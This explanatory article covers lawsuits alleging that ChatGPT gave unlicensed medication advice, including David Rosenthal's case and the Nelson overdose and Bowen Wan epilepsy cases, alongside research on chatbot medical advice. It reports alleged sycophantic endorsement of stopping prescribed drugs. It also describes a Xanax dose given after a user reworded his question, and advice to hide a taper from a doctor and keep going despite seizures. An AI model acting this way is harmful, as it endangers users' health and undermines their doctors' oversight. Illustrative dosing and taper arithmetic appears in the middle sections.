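# ChatGPT's alleged advice to David Rosenthal on choosing, dosing and stopping medication in 2025

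## What Rosenthal's complaint says happened in 2025

David Rosenthal is suing OpenAI over medication advice that he says its chatbot, ChatGPT, gave him in 2025. The October 2026 lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs, gave him doses and endorsed his departure from his prescribed treatment. It also alleges that this amounted to unlicensed medical advice and led to a mental health crisis and a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

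The evidence for even this short outline is thin. The headline and summary of CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) match its central point, that a lawsuit alleges ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. They do not name the man or mention a hospital. The available sources include neither the complaint (the filing that opens a civil lawsuit and states the plaintiff's allegations) nor any statement from Rosenthal's lawyers. His name, the year, the hospital stay and the details of the advice are provisional until one of those is found.

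A dated account of the conversations is therefore not possible. The missing facts include Rosenthal's diagnosis, his prescribed treatment, what he asked ChatGPT, which drugs and doses it discussed, what he then took or stopped taking, and how much time passed between the advice and his hospital stay. The phrase "departure from prescribed treatment" is also ambiguous. He may have stopped a drug entirely, lowered the dose or switched to something else, and the medical risks of these differ considerably.

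A complaint proves only that a plaintiff has made certain allegations. Such complaints can draw on chat logs, the plaintiff's memory and his lawyers' reading of both, and the reliability of each claim depends partly on its source. The allegation about doses should be the easiest to check, since a complete log would show whether ChatGPT gave a figure and what warnings came with it. The word "endorsed" is more open to interpretation, because it could describe an explicit instruction to stop a drug or a sympathetic reply to a man who had already decided to stop. No quotation from the chats has surfaced that would settle which is closer.

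The claim that the advice led to the crisis is even harder to prove, because a log of what the two sides wrote doesn't show what caused an illness. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a clinician calls the link between chatbot use and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem, since heavy use may itself be a symptom.

The available sources also don't give OpenAI's response to Rosenthal, the court, the exact filing date or any ruling. San Francisco Superior Court is handling many other suits over ChatGPT in a coordinated proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October and expected them to join the proceeding. By 1 December it covered 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against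 OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Nothing found so far shows that Rosenthal's suit is one of them.

Another gap concerns the software. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes its answers a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Further training shapes those continuations into the replies of a helpful assistant. A model version is a particular trained model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5, and OpenAI can update a model without changing its name. In late April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after release. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the problem, "overly supportive but disingenuous". The phrase fairly describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or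 their interests. Someone who asked GPT-4o about medication the week the update was live may have got a different answer from someone who asked a month earlier.

The model version can matter a great deal in a case about drug advice. In a separate suit over another user's overdose, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer the man's questions about drugs, and that an updated model began coaching him through drug use in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. That allegation doesn't show what Rosenthal saw. The model version he used and the months when his conversations took place remain unknown.

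## How a chatbot comes to recommend a drug and a dose

Whichever version of ChatGPT Rosenthal used, it had far less information than a psychiatrist writing a prescription. Both can draw on the drug names and dose ranges in textbooks, labels and websites, but a psychiatrist also finds out about the patient before choosing a drug and sees the patient again afterwards. The psychiatric drugs named below are examples, and Rosenthal is not known to have taken them.

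### What a prescriber checks

A prescriber starts with the diagnosis, because the same symptoms can call for different treatments. Someone who reports weeks of low mood and no energy may have depression, for which an antidepressant is a standard treatment. But the person may instead have bipolar disorder, in which depression alternates with mania, a state of abnormally high energy, little sleep and reckless judgement. An antidepressant taken on its own can then trigger mania, so prescribers ask about past spells of high energy and about bipolar disorder in the family, which people who feel depressed often don't think to mention. An underactive thyroid or heavy drinking can also cause low mood, and an antidepressant corrects neither.

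The next step is to review how the patient responded to earlier drugs. If a drug did nothing in two weeks at a low dose, the patient may not have taken enough of it, or taken it for long enough, to show whether it works. A severe reaction, however, may rule a drug out for good. An adviser who skips this step can recommend a drug that seems reasonable but previously put the patient in hospital.

The other drugs a person takes matter as much. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, can slow the kidneys' removal of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. The level of lithium in the blood then rises, and a toxic level is not far above an effective one. Ibuprofen is ordinary advice for a headache, so someone who doesn't mention taking lithium could get dangerous advice.

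Doctors get some of the necessary information from tests rather than questions. Before prescribing lithium, they order blood tests of the thyroid and the kidneys, which can be failing without causing symptoms. They later measure the level of lithium in the blood to set the dose. Valproate, another bipolar drug, can seriously harm a fetus, so they check for pregnancy. Some psychiatric drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, and an electrocardiogram can show who is at risk.

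The prescriber also asks directly about thoughts of suicide. The answer affects how many tablets the patient takes home and the choice of drug, since the older tricyclic antidepressants are much more dangerous in overdose than most newer ones. In the United States, antidepressants carry a warning about suicidal thoughts in children and young adults, mainly early in treatment, so the first follow-up appointment is especially important for these patients.

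During follow-up, the prescriber also titrates the drug, adjusting the dose in steps while watching the patient's response. Lamotrigine, for example, which is also used in bipolar disorder, can cause a severe and occasionally fatal rash. Raising the dose too fast increases that risk, so patients take several weeks to reach the usual amount, which can be dangerous as a starting dose.

### What the chatbot has instead

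A chatbot works from what the user types and whatever its memory feature has carried over from earlier conversations. It can't examine anyone, order a blood test or ring the pharmacy, and it has no follow-up appointment scheduled. If the user stops sleeping on the fourth day of a new drug, the chatbot gets that information only if the user comes back and mentions it, and a person becoming manic may feel too well to do so.

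A chatbot draws the drug name and the dose from patterns in the text it was trained on. Labels, leaflets and forum posts repeat the usual starting dose of a common drug, so the chatbot is likely to give that figure when a question names the drug. The figure is often correct, but it originally came with conditions, such as an adult patient with healthy kidneys and no interacting drugs, that a fluent answer can leave out. A web search can give the chatbot the current label, but not information about the user's kidney function.

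A chatbot can make up for much of the missing step by asking about mania before it discusses antidepressants, although it still has to rely on the user's own account. But a user who has already settled on a drug may ask only for its starting dose. That question has a correct answer whether or not the drug suits the user, so a chatbot that answers it directly can do so without checking the user's diagnosis, history or possible drug interactions.

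### Why a correct dose can be the wrong one

Drug labels give a dose meant for a typical patient, and they also list exceptions. The US label for citalopram, a common antidepressant, halves the maximum daily dose for people over 60. Valproate roughly doubles the level of lamotrigine in the blood, so patients who take both start on about half the usual dose of lamotrigine.

Repeated doses add a further complication. A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of it, and a patient who takes the next dose before the last one has gone will build up a store of the drug. Take an invented drug, swallowed once a day, with a half-life of h days, and call the level just after a single dose 1. A day later a fraction r = 2^(−1/h) is left, so the second dose brings the level to 1 + r. The third brings it to 1 + r + r², and so on. The sum approaches a ceiling:

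1/(1 − r) = 1/(1 − 2^(−1/h))

If a drug taken once a day has a half-life of one day, half of each dose remains when the next is due, and the drug can build up to at most 2 times the level of a single dose. If the half-life is five days, about 87% remains, and the maximum is about 7.7 times the level of a single dose.

| Level just after the dose on | Half-life 1 day | Half-life 5 days | Half-life 10 days |
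|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Day 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Day 7 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Day 14 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Ceiling | 2.0 | 7.7 | 14.9 |

The last two columns could describe one drug in two people, where the second person clears it half as fast because of age, a genetic difference or another medicine. Their levels are almost the same on day 3, so there is little sign of the difference in the first few days. If both keep taking the same correct dose, the second person ends up with nearly twice as much of the drug in their blood.

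The arithmetic also shows the danger of judging a drug too soon. On day 3, a patient taking the drug with the five-day half-life has reached only about a third of the eventual level. If he complains that nothing is happening and doubles the dose on a chatbot's suggestion, the level will eventually reach about 15 times that of the original single dose. Real drugs are less predictable, since absorption takes time and half-lives can change with the dose, but some do accumulate slowly. Fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, has a half-life of several days in regular use.

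Patients can be harmed by a correct dose if the instructions are badly worded. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) cites 2016 research by Yin and colleagues in which 84.4% of caregivers made dosing errors. The odds of an error were 4.6 times higher with instructions in teaspoons than in millilitres. For the 2026 paper, researchers scored six small models' answers to 50 patient questions separately for risky phrasing and factual errors. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so checking only the facts would miss much of the risk.

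### What studies of the advice have found

Language models often follow established guidelines when recommending a drug. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a December 2025 review, covered eight studies of clinical decisions. It found that ChatGPT followed depression guidelines more closely than mental health professionals did, and performed about as well as they did on taking patients off benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Xanax. ChatGPT's recommendations were worse in complex cases such as schizophrenia, where some were inappropriate or potentially harmful.

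*Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, from January 2025, compared the responses of AI models and human professionals to a short written case of depression. ChatGPT-4 recommended antidepressants every time, while rates among the other models and the professionals ranged from 59% to about 95%. It also recommended seeing a family doctor every time. That advice is defensible for a clear case of depression, but a message from a real user with bipolar disorder may look much the same.

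Tests that include hidden risks come closer to real prescribing. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates consultations using a database of 6,725 contraindications (reasons not to give a particular drug) and 28,781 drug interactions. The model has to pick the most suitable drug from a list. This fairly tests whether it can spot a conflict, but the model is still given the patient's details and a set of options, and a ChatGPT user may provide neither.

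Models have done worse on dosing, even for drugs whose dose limits are printed on the box. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol), most of them from Reddit. Two people had labelled each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", with the last used mainly when a necessary fact was missing. They agreed on 222 of the 230. The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%.

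GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, approved 48.2% of the prohibited doses and recognised only 9.5% of the ambiguous questions. In one case it approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. It had checked the daily total of 4,000 mg but missed the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. The much newer GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses and recognised 78.6% of the ambiguous questions, but its overall accuracy was barely higher, partly because it failed to approve many doses that the rules allowed.

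Kousar and colleagues also tried to help the models by reminding them to check the dose, the timing and any missing information. This made them more cautious but sometimes less accurate. Giving them a sheet of drug facts raised accuracy but could make them overlook missing information, which suggests that a chatbot may not be safe even when given the drug's label. The test was limited to a one-word decision and a sentence or two of explanation, whereas a ChatGPT reply has room for caveats and questions. It also left out psychiatric drugs, which tend to be harder.

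A language model can still give wrong or incomplete medication advice when it has the patient's records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, by having it review the records of 277 English patients for medication problems. An experienced clinician graded the output. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, along with about 17% of those who had none. But it identified all the issues and proposed the right intervention in only 46.9% of patients.

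The model failed to account for context six times as often as it got a fact wrong. For instance, it was overconfident where the record was uncertain, or applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. The test was hard because the researchers deliberately included many complex patients, the records contained no free-text notes, and the model had no reference books. Still, the model had a far fuller history than most people would type into a chat window.

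People may also get much less help from a chatbot than it could provide. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this gap in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

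When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

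Part of the loss came from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user gave only partial information at the start, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. More was lost because users often didn't pick the right condition from the ones the model had suggested. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

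The trial didn't cover drugs or doses, its participants were acting out an illness, and its models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would do better. The finding about partial information seems most relevant to prescribing. The researchers point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Someone who doesn't know that a week of little sleep and high energy matters is unlikely to mention it to a chatbot.

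### The case for asking anyway

A chatbot's advice can still be useful. A psychiatric appointment can be expensive and take weeks to arrange, while ChatGPT is available at any hour and has a free version. Bean and colleagues cite survey evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Many ordinary questions have accurate general answers, such as what a drug is for, which side effects are common or what to ask at the next appointment. A patient who learns from a chatbot that lithium and ibuprofen interact, and then tells the pharmacist, is safer as a result.

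Human prescribers also make mistakes. Normand and colleagues cite estimates that preventable medication harm affects around 5% of patients, and that medication errors cause between 1,700 and 22,000 deaths a year in the UK. They also describe a trial by Korom and colleagues in 15 Nairobi clinics, covering 39,849 visits, in which some clinicians had a checking tool based on GPT-4o. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers detected no harm from the tool's advice, although patient-reported outcomes hardly differed between the groups. The trial is good evidence for the technology when used by a clinician who has seen the patient and can overrule it, but much weaker evidence for a patient using a chatbot alone.

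### The bromide case and the Nelson lawsuit

Two cases illustrate the missing steps, though neither involves someone changing a prescribed psychiatric treatment, as Rosenthal allegedly did. In the first, from the medical case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

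The man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. By his account, he read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide could replace it. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. The doctors gave him fluids and an antipsychotic, risperidone. They gradually raised the dose to 3 mg a day, then tapered him off it before he left hospital about three weeks later. He was still stable without it at a check-up two weeks after he left.

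Bromide, for example, has a half-life of about 12 days, so by the formula above it can accumulate to nearly 18 times a single day's intake. The kidneys also clear it more slowly when the diet is short of chloride, so the man's experiment probably made the build-up worse.

ChatGPT's exact part in this is uncertain because the doctors never saw his conversation log. They believe he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The answer was defensible as chemistry, since the swap probably makes sense for uses such as cleaning, but it was dangerous for someone who meant to eat the substitute. Asking about the intended use could have revealed that. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with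 dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the company's services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

The overdose lawsuit mentioned earlier, over Sam Nelson's death, is much better documented. Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal drug. His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026, and their allegations remain untested. But his mother had already shared his chat logs with SFGATE, whose article *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) quotes from 18 months of them.

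In November 2023, Nelson, then a teenager, asked how much kratom would produce a strong high, adding that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and gave him no safety information beyond a suggestion to see a professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he wrote, and closed the tab. In February 2025, ChatGPT did suggest a dose. Nelson asked about combining a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT first told him it wasn't safe. After he changed the phrase to "moderate amount", it suggested how much Xanax to take, though he had given it no new information about his health.

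On the night he died, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken 15 grams of kratom and asked whether a small amount of Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he hadn't had other depressants such as alcohol. It then suggested 0.25 to 0.5 mg, the usual starting dose for anxiety on the drug's label, if the symptoms felt intense. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom. He also said that AI doesn't ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. ChatGPT was right to bring up alcohol, but it left Nelson to apply that condition himself. The toxicology report later showed a blood alcohol level of 0.125.

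The parents' lawyers give a starker account. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* calls the dose recommendation "unprompted" and quotes a lawyer as saying that ChatGPT gave no basic warning that the mix could be fatal. The log shows that Nelson raised Xanax himself and that ChatGPT warned of danger before giving the dose. "Unprompted" may still be fair for the dose itself, since he hadn't asked for one. The claim about warnings is also complicated by the complaint, which, according to PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son* (2026), notes that ChatGPT had earlier in the same conversation described mixing such sedatives as "how people stop breathing". The parents see the later Xanax suggestion as directly contradicting that statement.

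They also allege that ChatGPT's memory held a note that Nelson had a "severe" substance use disorder. If so, missing information can't fully explain the answer he got, because ChatGPT suggested a dose when the most important part of his history was already stored. The model in the NHS study also made mistakes when it had the patient's record. In a statement in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care.

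## Why endorsing a departure from prescribed treatment is dangerous

The Nelson lawsuit is about drugs that a young man took on his own initiative, while Rosenthal's complaint also concerns a patient who stopped following his doctor's instructions. The fullest account of that allegation is Al Bayan's *«تشات جي بي تي» متهم بمزاولة الطب دون ترخيص* (2026), an Arabic summary of the CBS News report, which names Rosenthal. According to the complaint, he had been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and had experienced depression and symptoms associated with bipolar disorder. He spent several weeks in psychiatric care in 2025, at first voluntarily and later under compulsory commitment.

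According to Al Bayan, the complaint says ChatGPT reassured Rosenthal when he decided not to follow his doctor's instructions about his medication. A chatbot could do other things for someone in that position, some of them useful.

### Four ways to respond to someone who wants to stop

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she feels well on lithium and would like to stop taking it. The chatbot could explain what tends to happen when people stop. It could help her prepare to talk to her doctor by listing her side effects and drafting her questions. It could design a taper, which is a schedule of doses and dates for reducing the drug in steps. Or, if she says she has already decided, it could tell her that she has made a good decision.

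A chatbot can explain a drug's risks well, much as a drug leaflet does, if it has identified the right drug. Helping a patient prepare for an appointment is safer still, because the decision then goes to someone who can examine the patient and see her again. A taper is a series of prescriptions, so a chatbot that writes one needs all the information a prescriber would check before choosing a dose.

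A chatbot can endorse a departure from prescribed treatment without making any claim about the drug. "You know your body best" contains no dose to check and no plainly false statement, so a reviewer looking only for factual errors would probably pass it. It may still remove a person's last hesitation before stopping a drug abruptly. The widely shared ChatGPT reply of April 2025 that praised a user for stopping medication was an endorsement of this kind.

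Rosenthal's allegation, as Al Bayan describes it, is also about endorsement. The article names no drug and doesn't mention a taper, but it says the decision was his, which makes it less likely that he is accusing ChatGPT of telling him to stop. The complaint also alleges constant praise, so the reassurance may have gone beyond a sympathetic reply. It is unclear what he did with his medication, and if he took more than his doctor prescribed, withdrawal would not be relevant.

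ChatGPT also allegedly kept giving him medical guidance after he left hospital, a dangerous time for psychiatric patients in general. Chung and colleagues pooled 100 studies in 2017 and found a suicide rate of 484 per 100,000 person-years after discharge, and 1,132 in the first three months.

### Withdrawal and relapse

Someone who stops taking a psychiatric drug can experience withdrawal, which is the body's reaction to losing a drug it has adapted to, or relapse, which is the return of the illness the drug was treating. The two require different responses, and a patient or a chatbot can easily mistake one for the other.

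To tell withdrawal from relapse, doctors look first at timing. With an antidepressant that has a half-life of about a day, withdrawal usually starts within a few days of the last dose or of a large cut, while relapse more often builds over weeks or months. Dizziness, nausea and brief sensations like electric shocks also suggest withdrawal, particularly in someone who never had them before treatment, whereas a relapse tends to resemble the person's earlier episodes. Feeling better within days of restarting the drug also points to withdrawal, since antidepressants generally take weeks to relieve depression.

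None of these signs conclusively distinguishes withdrawal from relapse. Anxiety, poor sleep and low mood occur in both. Fluoxetine leaves the body so slowly that withdrawal may not begin for weeks, by which time it looks like a relapse, and some people have withdrawal symptoms for months. A patient who mistakes withdrawal for relapse may conclude that she needs the drug for life. Mistaking relapse for withdrawal is worse in the short run, because she may wait for a deepening depression to pass.

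A 2024 review of 79 studies and about 21,000 patients, by Henssler and colleagues, provides the best estimate of how common antidepressant withdrawal is. About 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant had at least one symptom, compared with 17% of those who stopped a placebo, so expectation and ordinary ill health probably explain around half of the reported cases. Severe symptoms affected about 3%. Critics point out that many of the patients had taken the drugs for only a few months, so the figures may be too low for people who have taken them for years.

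Patients who stop a long-term antidepressant relapse more often than those who stay on it. The ANTLER trial (Lewis and colleagues, 2021) included 478 patients from English general practices who had taken an antidepressant long term and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued the drug and half came off it over about two months. The patients didn't know which group they were in. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, against 39% of those who continued.

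Stopping raised the risk of relapse considerably, but 44% of the people who stopped stayed well, and many people relapsed while taking their tablets. Some of the apparent relapses may have been withdrawal, since the symptoms overlap. The trial's results are a good reason for a doctor to discuss stopping with a patient who is well, but a chatbot can't use them to tell whether its user would relapse after stopping.

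### Why the answer depends on the drug

Those figures apply to antidepressants. Withdrawal from these drugs is usually unpleasant rather than dangerous, and the main worry is that depression will return. With other drugs, the most serious danger may come sooner or be of a different kind.

Benzodiazepines strengthen the brain's main calming signal, and regular use makes the brain less responsive to that signal. Stopping suddenly can cause severe anxiety, confusion or seizures, and withdrawal can be fatal. These risks are more serious than a relapse of the original anxiety. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, which the American Society of Addiction Medicine and other bodies published in 2025, suggests starting with dose reductions of 5 to 10% every two to four weeks and adjusting to the patient's response. A reply that congratulates a long-term user on throwing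 away the tablets could lead to an emergency within days.

Lithium causes few of the bodily symptoms that people associate with withdrawal, so stopping can seem easy, but the danger is mania. In 1991, Suppes and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of 257 patients with bipolar disorder and found that more than half of the new episodes came within ten weeks of stopping. This early peak suggests that stopping suddenly may itself provoke an episode, in addition to removing protection against the illness. Later studies found that patients who stopped over a few weeks did better than those who stopped abruptly.

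Mania can also lead someone to stop taking medication. A person who feels unusually well may see no reason to take a drug that dulls the feeling. A friend who had seen an earlier episode might recognise this. A chatbot receives a confident, articulate message about no longer needing medication, and if it agrees, it may be endorsing a decision that is a symptom of mania. Nobody has shown that this happened to Rosenthal, but his reported bipolar symptoms make it reasonable to check the chat logs for it.

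The relapse figures are starkest for antipsychotics. In a 2012 review of 65 trials in people with schizophrenia, Leucht and colleagues found that 64% of those switched to placebo relapsed within about a year, compared with 27% of those who stayed on the drug. Stopping can also cause nausea, sleeplessness and restlessness. Some researchers think that long treatment makes the brain more sensitive to dopamine, the chemical messenger that most antipsychotics block, and that psychosis soon after an abrupt stop is therefore partly a withdrawal effect. If they are right, many older trials exaggerate the benefit of staying on the drug, because patients in them were taken off it quickly.

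Slower reduction also carries a risk. In the RADAR trial, Moncrieff and colleagues (2023) assigned 253 people in England with schizophrenia or similar conditions either to stay on their antipsychotic or to reduce it gradually under supervision and stop if possible. After two years, 25% of the reduction group had had a relapse severe enough to need hospital admission, compared with 13% of the other group. The researchers had hoped that less medication would improve people's social lives, but it did not.

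### Why equal cuts do not have equal effects

A taper may look cautious on paper and still be abrupt. Many psychiatric drugs work by attaching to target sites in the brain, such as receptors, and the effect depends more closely on the share of sites the drug fills, its occupancy, than on the number of milligrams swallowed. A simple model of the relation is

occupancy = D/(D + K)

where D is the dose and K is the dose that fills half the sites. Take an invented drug with K = 5 mg and a patient who comes off 20 mg in four equal cuts.

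| Daily dose | Occupancy | Fall from the dose above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 80% | |
| 15 mg | 75% | 5 points |
| 10 mg | 67% | 8 points |
| 5 mg | 50% | 17 points |
| 0 mg | 0% | 50 points |

Each cut is 5 mg, but the last one has ten times the effect of the first. Most of the sites are already full at high doses, so each milligram fills fewer additional sites than it would at low doses. The slope of the curve is K/(D + K)², so one milligram changes occupancy by 0.8 percentage points at 20 mg and by 20 points close to zero.

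Halving the dose each time is gentler. Doses of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 mg give 80%, 67%, 50% and 33%, so the three reductions lose about 13, 17 and 17 points. Stopping from 2.5 mg then loses the remaining 33 points at once, even though 2.5 mg may seem too little to matter.

These figures are only illustrative and should not be used as a tapering schedule. K differs between drugs, blood levels differ between people on the same dose, and withdrawal doesn't follow occupancy exactly. Horowitz and Taylor argued for this kind of taper in 2019, using brain scans of people on antidepressants, but randomised evidence that it works better than a simpler reduction is still limited. The model is little use for lithium, which doesn't work by occupying a receptor like this.

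An easy start could mislead a patient. By this arithmetic, someone who halves a 20 mg dose and feels fine has lost only 13 points. If a chatbot takes that as proof that she never needed the drug, and she follows its encouragement to drop the rest, she loses another 67 points, about five times as much.

### The case for the patient's choice

Adults who can make their own medical decisions can generally refuse a drug, even when their doctor thinks they are wrong. The main exceptions are narrow legal ones, such as some kinds of compulsory treatment. Patients also have good reasons to want to stop. Antipsychotics can cause large weight gain and lasting movement problems, antidepressants often impair sexual function, and a prescription sometimes continues for years because nobody has reviewed it. A chatbot that treated every wish to stop as a danger sign would support prescriptions that a careful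 doctor might withdraw.

Some trial evidence supports people who want to take less medication. In the PREVENT trial, Kuyken and colleagues (2015) offered patients with recurrent depression mindfulness-based therapy and support to taper their antidepressant. Over two years, 44% of them relapsed, compared with 47% of patients who stayed on medication. The difference was too small to favour either approach, which is good news for someone who dislikes the drug. But the patients offered tapering had a therapist, a therapy group and a doctor who knew the plan.

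ChatGPT itself may sometimes help. The personal essay *Debugging my doctor* describes how its writer used ChatGPT to make a tapering chart and explained it to the doctor, who agreed that it made sense and now prescribes according to it. The writer thinks the alternative was standard advice that cut the dose too quickly, or stopping cold turkey from the smallest prescribed dose. Stopping from that dose would have unblocked five times as many receptors as the first cut, the same ratio as in the invented example above. This is one person's account, and nobody can check how the other taper would have gone, but it is a fair argument against banning the subject. The most reassuring part is that the doctor saw the chart.

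Refusing to advise can also be harmful, because someone told only to "talk to your doctor" may have no appointment for six weeks and may stop their medication that evening. Al Bayan reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT should have declined to advise Rosenthal about drugs and psychiatric conditions and sent him to his doctor or another qualified professional. That would have prevented the alleged endorsement, but read strictly, it would also have prevented a warning that stopping some drugs suddenly can cause seizures, which such a user needs to know.

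A reply can respect a patient's choice without agreeing with it. A patient makes a better decision about refusing treatment when she understands what she is refusing, and praise doesn't help her understand it. A supportive reply could acknowledge that the side effects are real and that the choice is hers, then ask which drug she takes, why, at what dose and for how long. It should also ask whether she has already stopped, because that affects how urgent the situation is.

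The rest of the reply depends on her answers. If she is still taking a benzodiazepine or lithium, it is most useful to ask her clearly not to stop suddenly and to ring the prescriber or a pharmacist first. If she stopped a week ago, telling her to resume the old dose may be wrong. Under lamotrigine's US label, for instance, patients who have been off it for more than five half-lives should build up again from the starting dose, because of the risk of the rash described earlier. A seizure, severe confusion or thoughts of suicide call for emergency help. After several nights with hardly any sleep, she should ring the prescriber the same day, and a relative who knows what her last episode looked like could keep watch.

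The chatbot could then offer to draft the message to the doctor. There is evidence that written information like this works. In the EMPOWER trial (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2014), researchers gave older long-term benzodiazepine users in Quebec a booklet that explained the drug's risks, encouraged them to stop and showed an example of a gradual taper. It also advised them to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, who could adjust the plan, before changing anything. Six months later, 27% had stopped, against 5% of a comparison group.

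### The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death

A second lawsuit from October 2026 alleges that a chatbot did the opposite. Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October over the February 2026 death of their only child, Bowen Wan. According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), she was a 31-year-old machine-learning engineer at Amazon in Seattle who had epilepsy.

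The complaint says she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine, which also prevents seizures, from 400 mg to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). ChatGPT allegedly designed the tapering schedule (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). It also allegedly told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it even when she had seizures (Gueta, *אל תספרי לרופא* ["Don't tell the doctor"], 2026).

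If this matches the logs, the advice about seizures is the most damaging part. A seizure while tapering an anti-seizure drug is the clearest sign that the patient needs medical help and perhaps the drug. The advice to hide the plan would have made that help less likely, since her doctor could not respond to a change they didn't know about.

Wan seems to have relied heavily on ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. The article's AI-generated summary describes her epilepsy as severe and mentions loneliness and the loss of her job. It also says that ChatGPT reassured her about warning signs, and that doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could well trigger seizures.

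A slower taper might not have saved her. Tapering an anti-seizure drug lowers the chance of withdrawal seizures, but the epilepsy is still there when the dose reaches zero. Even patients with well-controlled epilepsy run a considerable risk of seizures after stopping. In a British trial from 1991, the Medical Research Council's study group followed 1,013 people who had gone at least two years without a seizure. Two years after entering the trial, 78% of those assigned to continue treatment were still seizure-free, compared with 59% of those assigned to withdraw gradually.

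The King County medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, Colliander reports, citing the family's law firm. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die this way each year. Frequent convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor, so the parents' account is medically plausible. But people who take their medication as prescribed also die this way, and as EconoTimes notes, no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed. OpenAI responded that newer versions of ChatGPT are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention, Gueta reports.

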